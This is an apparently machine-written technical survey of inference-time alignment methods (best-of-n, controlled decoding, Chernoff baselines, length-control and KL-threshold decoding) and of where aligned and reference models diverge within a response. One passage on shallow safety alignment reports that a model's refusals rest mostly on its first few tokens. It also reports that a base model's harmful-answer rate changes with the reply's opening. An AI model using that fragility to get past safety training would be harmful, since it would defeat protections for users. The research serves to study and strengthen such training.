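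Beirami and colleagues also proved that best-of-n beats a fresh response from the reference at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, or 80% for $n=4$. This limit applies when the judge is the reward model that made the selection. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that, with an imperfect reward model, true reward can fall once $n$ passes a critical point. Their alternative uses rejection sampling to limit how heavily it favours rare, high-scoring responses, and its guarantee does not weaken as $n$ grows. A milder variant of best-of-n, soft best-of-n, picks one of the $n$ responses at random with weights $e^{r/\beta}$. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) treats this variant as an approximation to the optimal policy.

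### Controlled decoding

Best-of-n compares only finished responses. In controlled decoding, Mudgal and colleagues score unfinished text with a prefix scorer, a network $V_\theta$ that estimates the average reward $V_{\text{ref}}$ defined earlier. They trained it with two different losses.

CD-FUDGE adapts an earlier method called FUDGE. It takes a complete response from the reference and trains the scorer to predict that response's final reward from every prefix, written $y_{\le t}$:

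$$\ell_F=\tfrac12\sum_t\big(V_\theta(x,y_{\le t})-r(x,y)\big)^2$$

The final reward of one response is a noisy target, but the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average reward over all continuations, which is the value needed for decoding.

CD-Q uses the fact that the value of a partial text equals its average value after one more token. Its target is therefore the scorer's own average prediction one step later:

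$$\ell_Q=\tfrac12\sum_t\big(V_\theta(x,y_{\le t})-v_t\big)^2,\qquad v_t=\sum_z\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\,V_\theta(x,y_{\le t},z)$$

At the end of a response, $v_t$ is the actual reward. Each training update treats $v_t$ as a fixed number. CD-Q can learn from responses that other models or people wrote, but it needs the reference model's next-token probabilities during training.

One of the two ways Mudgal and colleagues use the scorer is tokenwise sampling, which puts $V_\theta$ into the token-level formula given earlier. A fixed $\beta$ does not fix the total divergence. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) gives an upper bound on this divergence of $TB/\beta$ nats for a response of at most $T$ tokens, where $B$ is the limit on the reward. For 100 tokens, a reward limit of 1 and $\beta=0.5$, the bound is 200 nats, which is far too loose to be a practical guarantee.

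Blockwise selection is closer to best-of-n. The program samples $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens each from the reference, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats until the response ends. Each block is a small best-of-K choice, so the bound for a response of $L$ tokens is the best-of-K bound times the number of blocks, averaged over prompts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\le\Big(\log K-\frac{K-1}{K}\Big)\Big\lceil\frac{L}{M}\Big\rceil$$

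With $K=6$, each block adds at most 0.96 nats of KL divergence. The bound for three blocks is 2.88 nats, about the same as the 2.93 for best-of-50 on whole responses.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Mudgal and colleagues ran their main experiments on a small PaLM 2 model, replying to Reddit conversations. They first rewarded length, using $\log(T/1024)$ for a reply of $T$ tokens, so that errors in a reward model could not distort the results. Blockwise CD-Q with $K=6$ reached about the same length and divergence as best-of-50. Tokenwise sampling with either CD-Q or CD-FUDGE also beat PPO, DPO and IPO, a relative of DPO. Blockwise CD-FUDGE did worse than blockwise CD-Q, and the team suspected that its noisier predictions were the cause, since choosing the highest-scoring of several candidates also favours those whose scores are mistakenly high.

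The results were weaker when the reward was a learned judgement of helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger PaLM 2 model compared the replies with the base model's. Tokenwise sampling gained little over the training-based methods, and blockwise selection gained considerably more, but neither matched best-of-K. The quality of the scorers probably explains part of this gap. On a test set of human preferences, the full reward model ranked the preferred response higher 71% of the time, and both prefix scorers did so about 63% of the time. The ranking of methods was similar for summarisation, with best-of-K first, blockwise CD-Q second and IPO third.

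To offset the increase in reply length, the team added a negative length reward when choosing between blocks. This kept the average length at the base model's level but lowered the win rate. Some of the original gain may have come from length, since reward models and AI judges often favour longer answers, but limiting length can also remove useful content. Changing the balance between the two rewards required no new training, whereas PPO or DPO would have needed a separate training run for each balance.

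A scorer trained with the small model also performed about as well as best-of-K when it guided two other PaLM 2 models. Longer blocks generally gave a better tradeoff than shorter ones, up to the maximum of 32 tokens tested. This finding is less certain because the charts use the KL bound for blockwise selection, which is loose when candidates repeat. Candidates often repeat in blocks of a few tokens, so the tradeoff for short blocks may be better than the charts show.

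These experiments showed that a learned score for unfinished text can replace many complete samples, at least when the reward is easy to predict. They covered small models and divergences below 10 nats, and the HH and summarisation results rely on one family of AI judges.

### From average rewards to cheaper exact sampling

Later work widened the choice of models and replaced average rewards with soft values, as in Zhou and colleagues' method. *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) keeps several aligned models and chooses one for each token based on its estimated long-term reward. It is an early method related to the rules that switch between an aligned model and its reference.

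*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the amount of computation needed to sample from the optimal policy when the program can only draw samples from the original model. Rejection sampling, applied earlier to complete responses, can also work one generation step at a time. The program draws a candidate step and accepts it with probability $e^{(V-C)/\beta}$, where $V$ is the step's soft value and $C$ is the highest possible reward. With exact soft values, this reproduces the optimal policy, but the program rejects most candidates if few have soft values close to $C$. When $(C-V)/\beta$ is 5 for every candidate, the program accepts about one in 148.

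Learnable Chernoff Baselines (LCBs) replace $C$ with a ceiling that a trained function sets for each partial output. If the ceiling is only one unit above the candidates on the same scale, the program accepts more than one in three. The program always accepts candidates that exceed their ceiling, but the optimal policy would favour them even more strongly, which causes a small error. The user chooses $\delta$, a limit on how often a candidate may exceed its ceiling. A smaller $\delta$ raises the ceilings, which reduces the error but requires more draws. The Chernoff bound, a standard limit on the probability of extreme values, determines how high each ceiling must be.

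Madhow and colleagues proved an upper bound on the difference between LCB sampling and exact rejection sampling with the same value estimates. The bound is proportional to $\delta$ and grows when values are hard to predict one step ahead. Errors in the value estimates add to it. In LCB sampling, $\beta$ sets the tradeoff between reward and divergence, and $\delta$ sets how much accuracy is given up to reduce computation.

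One test of the method used LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter language model that fills in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The model had to write a three-sentence story whose sentences began with A, B and C, and it earned a third of a point for each correct letter.

| Method | Average reward | Calls to LLaDA, relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.766 | 1.00 |
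| Best-of-2 | 0.893 | 2.00 |
| LCBs, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.917 | 1.59 |
| Step-by-step rejection sampling, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.923 | 12.60 |

The margins of error for the last three rewards overlap, so the clear result is the saving in computation. In another test, with a learned reward model and 102 unseen prompts, LCBs again achieved higher reward than best-of-n for the same computation. The theory also covers ordinary left-to-right models of limited length, but the experiments used only diffusion models. The main comparisons also measured reward against computation, not divergence.

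### What each method costs

| Method | Setting | Needed besides the reference | Computation for one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | $a$ | Aligned policy | Two model runs per token, about double the time and memory |
| Best-of-n | $n$ | Reward model | $n$ full responses and $n$ reward scores |
| Tokenwise controlled decoding | $\beta$ | Prefix scorer | One scorer call per token, if it covers all candidates |
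| Blockwise controlled decoding | $K$ and $M$ | Prefix scorer | $K$ blocks and $K$ scores for each block kept |
| LCBs | $\beta$ and $\delta$ | Value network and ceilings | A variable number of draws per step |

Several methods reduce the extra computation that mixing adds to each response. Liu and colleagues suggest using mixing to find a promising $\beta$ and then retraining once at that value. They also averaged the two models' weights to make a single model, which runs at normal speed but performed worse. Zhu and colleagues instead trained the reference to reproduce the mixed distribution. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that solved 30.0% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and an aligned version that solved 37.5%. After 200 training steps at $a=1.5$, the new model solved 41.3% with slightly shorter answers than the aligned version. At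 $a=10$ it solved only 29.6%. A second design keeps $a$ adjustable within one model by adding a trained copy of its bottom layer, but this doubles the memory for stored context and slows generation.

When decoding is controlled token by token, a scorer that returns one number per text has to evaluate each candidate token separately. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes scoring only the candidates that the reference model considers most probable. This avoids most of the evaluations but excludes less likely tokens that might lead to a higher reward.

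Best-of-n and blockwise selection generate the same number of tokens when $n=K$ and the responses are equally long. Blockwise selection can show the user text after the first $M$ tokens, while best-of-n must finish every candidate first. In Mudgal and colleagues' experiments with 4, 8 or 16 parallel samples, blockwise CD-Q beat best-of-K on a DPO-trained model when the reward was length. For helpfulness and harmlessness, best-of-4 and blockwise selection at $K=4$ performed about equally, both on a DPO-trained model. At a total divergence of about 5 nats, $K=8$ on a DPO model gave a tradeoff similar to that of $K=32$ on the original model.

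## Where in a response do aligned and reference models differ?

The aligned and reference models give nearly the same next-token probabilities at most positions in a response, and on average they differ most in the first few tokens. How strong this pattern is depends on the kind of training, the prompts, and the text on which researchers compare the models. Mixing applies the same coefficient at every position, regardless of how much the models differ there.

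### The first token-by-token comparisons

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared pre-trained models with their chat versions. They had the chat model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token, and checked how the pre-trained model ranked each token given the same preceding text. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were also the pre-trained model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic words, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", or parts of refusals and safety warnings. The models mostly agreed on factual content. The KL divergence between the models shrank as the response went on, and soon after the fifth token the chat model's choices had an average rank below five under the pre-trained model.

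These figures combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training, because the reference is the pre-trained model. Isolating the effect of preference training requires comparing the aligned model with its SFT checkpoint.

Safety training gave a sharper version of the same pattern. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Xiangyu Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) computed the divergence from Llama-2-7B-Chat to the pre-trained Llama 2 at each token position in harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, a pattern they named shallow safety alignment. A pair of Gemma models gave a similar curve.

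Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Those few words largely determine what follows, so safety behaviour that exists only in the opening of a response is fragile. The pre-trained Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to between 2.1% and 16.4% when the researchers started its reply with one of five refusal openings.

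Xiangyu Qi and colleagues concluded that most of the KL divergence produced by safety training occurs in the first few tokens. Their measurements support this only indirectly, because they used harmful answers written by a version of GPT-3.5. The chain rule weights each position by how often the aligned policy reaches it, and the chat models almost never write such answers. The measurements therefore show where the models differ on unlikely text, but don't show how the divergence is distributed across the chat models' own responses.

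### After preference training and reinforcement learning

In the comparison that bears most directly on DPO, Xuan Qi and colleagues measured the divergence between their DPO-trained Llama 3 model and its SFT checkpoint on 1,000 instructions from two public datasets. The divergence was high over the early tokens and much lower later. Both models had already had supervised fine-tuning, so preference training alone can produce an early peak, but this result covers only one pair of models.

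*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) provides more detailed measurements for models trained to reason. It compares the pre-trained Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. One version used SimpleRL, which keeps the model fairly close to its starting point. The other used DAPO, which has no KL penalty and allows larger increases in a token's probability at each update. Each trained model wrote 32 answers to every problem in the 2024 AIME, and the team compared its next-token probabilities with the pre-trained model's at every position.

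The team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the KL divergence. It is the average of the KL divergences from each of the two distributions to their midpoint. It is symmetric and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. For the "Sure" and "Sorry" table in the first section, it is 0.066 nats while the KL divergence is 0.237 nats, so the two scales are not interchangeable.

Reinforcement learning left most of the model's predictions nearly unchanged, even without a KL penalty. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. On average, it peaked at the start of the response, fell through the middle and rose slightly towards the end. The Qwen team attribute the early peak to choices about the overall approach, and the later rise to the format of the final answer and the decision to stop.

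Individual responses varied widely around this average, with isolated positions of high divergence throughout. The token itself was a weak predictor of these positions. For example, "the" was among the most common tokens at high-divergence positions, but most of its occurrences showed almost no divergence. The pre-trained model's uncertainty was a better predictor for SimpleRL, which mainly changed predictions where that uncertainty was high. DAPO also changed some predictions in which the pre-trained model had high confidence.

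Supervised fine-tuning of the same pre-trained model produced many more high-divergence positions, and the divergence stayed elevated along the whole response, though it was still greater near the start. Fine-tuning therefore does not always confine its changes to a few positions. The Qwen team point out that supervised fine-tuning makes a model imitate text supplied to it, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of text the model already produces. For the same reason, the choice of reference matters, because an aligned model may differ from its SFT checkpoint at few positions and from the pre-trained model at many.

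### Peaks, totals and quality

Later tokens can contribute most of the total divergence even when the average divergence per token peaks in the opening. Suppose two models diverge by 1 nat at each of the first five tokens and by 0.02 nats at every later token. In a response of 100 tokens, the first five contribute 5 nats and the rest contribute 1.9. In a response of 500 tokens, the first five still contribute 5 nats, but the rest contribute 9.9. The opening contributes most of the total only if responses are short or the later divergence is very close to zero.

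A large divergence can also have little effect on quality. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) describes an extreme case. When answering GSM8K mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma4-31B puts nearly all its probability on a single first token, while the pre-trained version spreads its probability more widely. Yet when the researchers made the tuned model start with less probable tokens, its accuracy hardly changed. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the most probable first token was between about a thousand and ten million times as probable as the twentieth, but accuracy differed by at most 6.3 percentage points between responses starting with one and those starting with the other. If a reference model gave the most probable token a probability of 0.3, a tuned model that always chose it would add 1.2 nats of divergence at that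 position, with little or no gain in accuracy.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports something similar for positions anywhere in a response. The researchers searched for the positions where two models diverged most relative to their combined uncertainty, then let each model continue from there. The examples they found were mostly formatting differences, such as whether to use a heading or typeset an equation. The search did not reveal more interesting differences in behaviour.

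Some openings affect accuracy. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning, which consistently began its answers with "Alright, I have this problem". They made the model from before this training begin with "Alright" and write the rest itself. Its accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model, so one word supplied about a third of the gain. By using the trained model's tokens at scattered positions, the team found that most of the remaining gain depended on later choices.

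### Training on the beginnings of responses

Xuan Qi and colleagues also used training data to test whether the beginning of a response contains most of the evidence about which response people prefer. If it does, a reward model should lose little accuracy when it learns only from beginnings. They cut both responses in each preference pair to the same fraction of their length and trained reward models, based on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, on the shortened pairs. They then tested the models on RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs on which guessing would score 50%.

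| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 70.00% | 69.92% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91% | 73.27% | 71.94% | 70.18% | 63.55% |
| RLHFlow | 65.96% | 72.16% | 69.71% | 62.44% | 55.62% |
| SHP | 70.08% | 70.56% | 69.89% | 68.82% | 67.12% |

Discarding the second half of every response barely lowered accuracy, and raised it for RLHFlow. Keeping less than half reduced accuracy by widely varying amounts. The team included SHP, whose responses were written by people, to check whether the pattern arises only in text written by language models. It also held for SHP, where keeping only a quarter of each response lowered accuracy by just three points.

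DPO gave similar results. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Skywork pairs and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length. The win rate was 21.45% before training, 24.90% after training on full responses, and 25.19% after training on only the first half of each response. Training on the first 40% gave 24.85%, and training on the first third gave 23.51%, which preserves about 60% of the gain from full responses. Training on the first quarter gave no benefit, with a win rate of 21.13%.

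The overall RewardBench scores obscure large changes within categories. For Skywork, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% with full responses to 59.8% with the first quarter, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 74.5%. For UltraFeedback, chat fell only from 79.5% to 76.4%, but reasoning fell from 70.6% to 56.5%. RLHFlow's improvement at half length came almost entirely from reasoning, which rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. A gain of 24 points from deleting half the text suggests that the full responses contained a misleading cue, or that results vary considerably between training runs. It is only weak evidence that people's preferences depend mainly on openings.

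Cutting responses to a fraction of their length also preserves which one is longer. If one response has 400 tokens and the other 200, their first quarters have 100 and 50. A reward model trained on these quarters could learn to favour length without using anything else in the text. Cutting both responses to the same number of tokens would remove the length difference wherever both were long enough.

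Another explanation is redundancy. A careful writer tends to be careful throughout, so the second half of a response might be as useful as the first half for identifying the better response. Training on second halves alone would test this, but Xuan Qi and colleagues kept only the beginnings when they truncated responses. They found that a DPO model's implicit reward agreed better with human choices when it was computed over more of each response, which suggests that later text adds some information.

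Cutting a 300-token response in half still leaves 150 tokens, far more than the handful where the safety-trained models differed most. When Xuan Qi and colleagues trained on the first 10% of UltraFeedback responses, average accuracy on that dataset's own tests was 70.5%, compared with 88% for full responses. The experiments therefore support the claim that the first 40% or 50% of a response often contains enough information to train on, but not that the first few tokens do. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of which parts of a response shape preferences, and warn that training on truncated data may improve scores while moving a model further from what people value.

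### Why training changes the opening most

One explanation lies in the training examples. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues note that people rarely write demonstrations in which an answer changes course partway through. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only what the policy writes. Once nearly all replies to a harmful request begin with a refusal, training rarely samples any other continuation and so does little to change it.

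Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, proposed a mechanism that would operate even with complete responses as training examples. Autoregressive consistency is their name for a language model's tendency to continue a text in the way it began. In its idealised form, for any small $\epsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ after which the pre-trained model is nearly certain of each next token in the training response:

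$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{\le t})>1-\epsilon\qquad\text{for all }t>t_c$$

Training changes little at positions where the model already gives the correct token a high probability. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient raises the correct token's logit in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. If the first word of a refusal has probability 0.05, this factor is 0.95, but if a later word has probability 0.99 once the refusal is under way, it is only 0.01. Most of the change therefore goes into starting the refusal, because the model can already continue one.

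Lyu and colleagues proved a version of this argument for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. At the start of training, the sensitivity of the late-position probabilities to the model's parameters $\theta$ satisfies

$$\big\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})\big\rVert<C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where $C$ limits how strongly the logits respond to the parameters. With a small enough learning rate and bounded gradients, the late distributions then stay close to the pre-trained model's for a fixed number of training steps.

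The assumption of near-certainty is much stronger than what Lyu and colleagues observed. They measured the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each actual next token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. It rose sharply after the first few positions, but they argue that levels around 0.5 are already high for ordinary language, where many wordings are possible. At that level $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and the bound becomes $C$, which holds for any distribution and so rules nothing out. The data support a weaker form of the mechanism, in which later tokens receive less correction but still some. The mechanism should work best for refusals, which are formulaic, and less well for open-ended answers.

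*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that affect them receive gradient contributions from many terms of the training loss. The argument applies to supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO, so it could help explain why all three produce an early peak. It does not explain why supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B changed so many more positions than reinforcement learning did.

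In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) examined what kind of change each token position needs, rather than how much training changes it. They froze all of a pre-trained Llama 2 model except its final linear layer, which turns the model's internal state into logits, and trained an adjustment to that layer to match the chat version's next-token probabilities. They call what this adjustment can learn "superficial knowledge" because it can change the choice of words but not how the model processes the text.

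In 100 test responses, the pre-trained and chat models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens. The adjusted layer removed nearly all of that early difference, but less of the difference at later positions. The adjusted model matched the chat model on tests of harmful and toxic output. On GSM8K, the adjustment raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat model.

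In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the adjusted model was asked for the total price of some pastries. It set out the calculation step by step, much as the chat model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. The chat model's preferred token differed from the pre-trained model's at the digit the adjusted model got wrong. The adjustment easily reproduced the large early differences, which mostly affected style, but missed the single late token that determined whether the answer was right.

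### Models that differ later

If training mainly changes the parts of a response that the reward depends on, different rewards should make the divergence appear in different places. Two safety methods from late 2026 fit this prediction. One of them, *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), trained reasoning models with rewards that covered both the written reasoning and the final answer. Among other things, the reasoning had to assess whether the request was harmful, and the answer had to agree with that assessment. The divergence from the trained model to the original stayed high along the whole response on safety prompts and low on general prompts. The values at late positions need some caution, because the average at each position includes only the responses long enough to reach it.

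*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also concentrated the change in one part of the response, but in a different place. Its models assess the user's intention, then write an explicit decision to comply or refuse before replying. One version of the reward checks little more than whether the decision is correct. The divergence between the trained model and an untrained one with the same instructions extended across the assessment, peaked near the usual position of the decision, and faded during the reply.

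Ma and colleagues scored every model on replies from the original model, which did not have the instructions and so wrote no assessment or decision. This complicates the reading above, because the peak matches the decision's usual position, not an actual decision in the text. Their ablation is more direct evidence that the decision matters. When they trained a model without the decision line, safety fell on every test set, even though the assessment and the reward were unchanged.

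Differences between aligned and reference models are therefore often concentrated early in the response, but this depends on the training. A decoder that switched to the reference model after a fixed number of tokens would suit an aligned model that differs from the reference in the opening tokens. With a model like Sun and colleagues', it would switch while the two models still differed.

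## What do length control and KL threshold decoding do, and do they work?

In July 2025, Xuan Qi and colleagues presented two decoding rules at the GEM workshop on evaluating generated text. The rules are based on their finding that divergence peaks early in a response. If the aligned model's useful changes come mostly at the start, the reference model can write the rest without adding divergence. Both rules take each token from either the aligned policy or the reference policy, not a blend of the two.

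### The two rules

Length control decoding has one setting, a number of tokens $t$:

1. Give the prompt to the aligned model and sample up to $t$ tokens from it. If it draws the end marker, stop.
2. Give the prompt and those $t$ tokens to the reference model.
3. Sample from the reference model until it draws the end marker.

The reference policy generates the whole response at $t=0$, and the aligned policy generates all of it if $t$ is at least the maximum response length. The "length" in the name is the length of the opening that the aligned policy generates. The reference policy ends most responses, so $t$ does not fix their total length.

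KL threshold control decoding has a setting $b$, measured in nats. With $s$ standing for the prompt and the text so far, each step works as follows:

1. Run both models on $s$ to get their next-token distributions.
2. Compute the divergence $d(s)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{al}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$.
3. If $d(s)>b$, sample the next token from the aligned policy. Otherwise sample it from the reference policy.
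4. Append the token, and repeat until it is the end marker.

At $b=0$ this rule reproduces the aligned policy, because the two models are identical wherever $d(s)=0$. If $b$ is larger than every divergence encountered during decoding, all tokens come from the reference policy. Raising $b$ therefore tends to reduce the number of aligned tokens, whereas raising $t$ increases it. The threshold rule does not depend on position, so it can switch between the two policies many times in one response.

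On a reward-KL plot, the curves for length control, KL threshold decoding and mixing all start at the reference policy and pass through the aligned policy. Comparing the methods therefore means comparing their rewards at the same KL divergence between those two points. Only mixing can go past the aligned policy.

### A six-token example

Suppose a response has six tokens and the models' divergence at each position is the same whatever the earlier tokens were.

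| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence (nats) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 2.77 |
| Cost at $t=2$ | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Cost at $b=0.35$ | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.4 |

The aligned policy's divergence is 2.77 nats. Length control with $t=2$ takes only the first two tokens from the aligned policy, which gives a divergence of 2.0 nats. A threshold of $b=0.35$ selects positions 1, 2 and 5, which gives 2.4 nats. Any $b$ from 0.4 to just under 0.8 would select only positions 1 and 2, the same choice as $t=2$. The two rules give different results here because the divergence rises at position 5. If it fell steadily along the response, every threshold would match some value of $t$.

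With three aligned tokens, the KL divergence from the reference policy is 2.3 nats under length control and 2.4 nats under the threshold rule. When divergences don't depend on earlier tokens, as in this example, the threshold rule never gives a lower total divergence than length control for the same number of aligned tokens, because it picks the positions where the models differ most. At $b=0.35$ it leaves half of the tokens to the reference policy but removes only 13% of the divergence.

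Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much reward the selected tokens add. A switching rule is useful only if it does better than choosing a model at random for each response. Suppose a program uses the aligned policy for the whole response with probability $q$ and the reference policy otherwise. The average reward is then a fraction $q$ of the way from the reference's reward to the aligned policy's. Because KL divergence is convex, the divergence is at most $q$ times the aligned policy's. At $t=2$ the example uses 72% of the aligned policy's divergence, so the first two tokens must add more than 72% of its reward gain. At $b=0.35$ the selected tokens must add more than 87%.

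An early peak in divergence therefore doesn't make early switching efficient by itself, because length control incurs all the divergence in that peak. Length control works well only if the reward is even more concentrated in the opening than the divergence is.

### What length control costs and gains

Only the first $t$ tokens add to the divergence, so by the chain rule the total is

$$K(t)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{al}}}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{\min(t,T)}d(x,y_{<k})\Big]$$

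where $T$ is the length of the aligned policy's response. The average is over responses from the aligned policy because that policy writes all the text that the formula uses. $K(t)$ never falls as $t$ rises, and it never exceeds the aligned policy's own divergence.

This makes length control easy to calibrate. A developer can generate one set of responses with the aligned policy, average the divergence at each position, and take a running sum of the averages to get $K(t)$ for every $t$. To keep the average divergence near 5 nats, for example, the developer would pick the largest $t$ for which $K(t)$ is below 5. The divergence will be higher than that on some prompts because $K(t)$ is an average.

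The expected reward is

$$R(t)=\mathbb{E}_{y_{\le t}\sim\pi_{\text{al}}}\big[V_{\text{ref}}(x,y_{\le t})\big]$$

where $V_{\text{ref}}$ is, as before, the average reward when the reference writes the rest. An aligned opening can improve the whole response, because the reference model continues in the way the text began, and that continuation costs nothing. Refusals are the clearest case, as the experiment with refusal openings for the pre-trained Llama 2 showed.

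Raising $t$ by one adds $R(t+1)-R(t)$ of reward and $K(t+1)-K(t)$ of divergence. If the extra divergence is positive, the step is worthwhile when the extra reward divided by the extra divergence is greater than the developer's $\beta$. The change in reward can be negative. For example, the aligned model might open with a plan for a long calculation that it could carry out but the reference model could not, when a plainer opening would have led to a better answer.

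### Why the threshold is not a cap

The name "KL threshold control" might suggest that $b$ limits the divergence. It is a lower limit on what each selected position costs. If $N_b$ is the number of positions at which the rule uses the aligned policy, and $\pi_b$ is the resulting decoding policy, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_b\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_b}\Big[\sum_{k:\,d(x,y_{<k})>b}d(x,y_{<k})\Big]>b\;\mathbb{E}[N_b]$$

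whenever the rule selects any positions at all. In the six-token example the right-hand side is $3\times0.35=1.05$ nats, and the true total is 2.4. There is no corresponding upper limit. One selected position might cost 0.4 nats or 8, and the number of selected positions can grow with the response. If 20 of the 500 tokens in a response exceed a threshold of 0.5, those 20 tokens cost more than 10 nats. A decoder with a true cap would do the reverse, holding the aligned policy back at the positions where the models differ most.

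Raising the threshold doesn't always lower the total KL divergence. Suppose the first token is A or B. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and the aligned policy gives A a probability of 0.9, a divergence of 0.37 nats. After A the models' distributions are identical, but after B they differ by 3 nats at the next token. If the aligned policy samples every token, it rarely produces B, and the total is $0.37+0.1\times3=0.67$ nats. With $b=0.4$, the rule samples the first token from the reference, which produces B half the time. The rule then uses the aligned policy for the token after B, so the total more than doubles to $0.5\times3=1.5$ nats.

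The example is contrived, but the same cause applies beyond it. Changing $b$ changes the text that the threshold rule produces, and therefore which partial texts the decoder reaches. A developer can't use responses from the aligned policy to predict how much is lost at a given threshold, and has to generate text with each value of $b$ and measure the loss.

The threshold rule also ranks positions by their cost, which differs from their value per nat. This is easiest to see with the aligned policy's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_{\text{al}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Taking one token from the aligned policy instead of the reference raises that token's average implicit reward by

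$$\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{al}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{al}})\big]$$

and costs only the first of the two divergences. For the "Sure" and "Sorry" table in the first section, the two directions were 0.237 and 0.320 nats, so the gain is $2.35\beta$ per nat. When two distributions are close, the two directions are nearly equal and the gain is about $2\beta$ per nat, whether the position costs 0.01 nats or 0.1. By this measure, a large divergence is not a better purchase just because it is large.

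The rule makes more sense if small differences between the models are mostly side effects of training that don't increase reward. They can add up to a substantial KL divergence over a long response. Suppose 20 positions have a divergence of 0.5 nats each and 480 have 0.01 nats each. The small ones contribute 4.8 of the 14.8 nats, and any threshold between 0.01 and 0.5 would remove them. If they contribute nothing to quality, the rule cuts the divergence by about a third without losing any reward.

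### Computing costs

Length control runs one model at a time. For a 300-token response with $t=50$, the aligned model generates the first 50 tokens and the reference model generates the remaining 250. At the switch, the reference model must process the prompt and the first 50 tokens, but it processes those tokens in parallel, which is much faster than generating them. Both models still have to be available, either in memory together or on separate machines.

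Threshold control runs both models at every position because computing the divergence requires both distributions. The same 300-token response therefore takes 300 runs of each model, even if the reference policy supplies nearly all of the tokens. This is about as much compute as mixing uses.

The 1,000-sample estimate that Qi and colleagues use at each position saves almost no computation compared with the exact sum. Both models have already produced probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and summing over roughly 128,000 tokens takes on the order of a million operations, compared with about 16 billion for one run of an 8-billion-parameter model.

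Sampling also adds errors near the threshold, which the exact sum avoids. In the six-token example, positions 3 and 5 lie only 0.05 nats from $b=0.35$. With 1,000 samples, the standard error at divergences of this size is typically 0.02 to 0.03 nats, so the rule would misclassify each position a few percent of the time. The relative error is greater when $b$ is small. At a true divergence of 0.002 nats, the standard error is about as large as the divergence. The estimate can also fall below zero, so a decoder that uses it at $b=0$ will sometimes sample from the reference where the models do differ.

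Qi and colleagues present the two rules partly as a way to trade alignment against computational efficiency, but their decoding experiment measured only reward and divergence. Length control probably runs faster than mixing, but the threshold rule, as they describe it, does not.

### The experiment

Qi and colleagues tested the rules on the two models whose divergence by position they had already measured. The aligned policy was LLaMA3-iterative-DPO-final, and the reference policy was LLaMA3-SFT, the supervised checkpoint it started from, which was trained from Llama-3-8B. They drew 1,000 random instructions from the Alpaca and UltraFeedback training sets and generated responses with various values of $t$ and $b$. The baseline was token-by-token mixing at different values of $a$.

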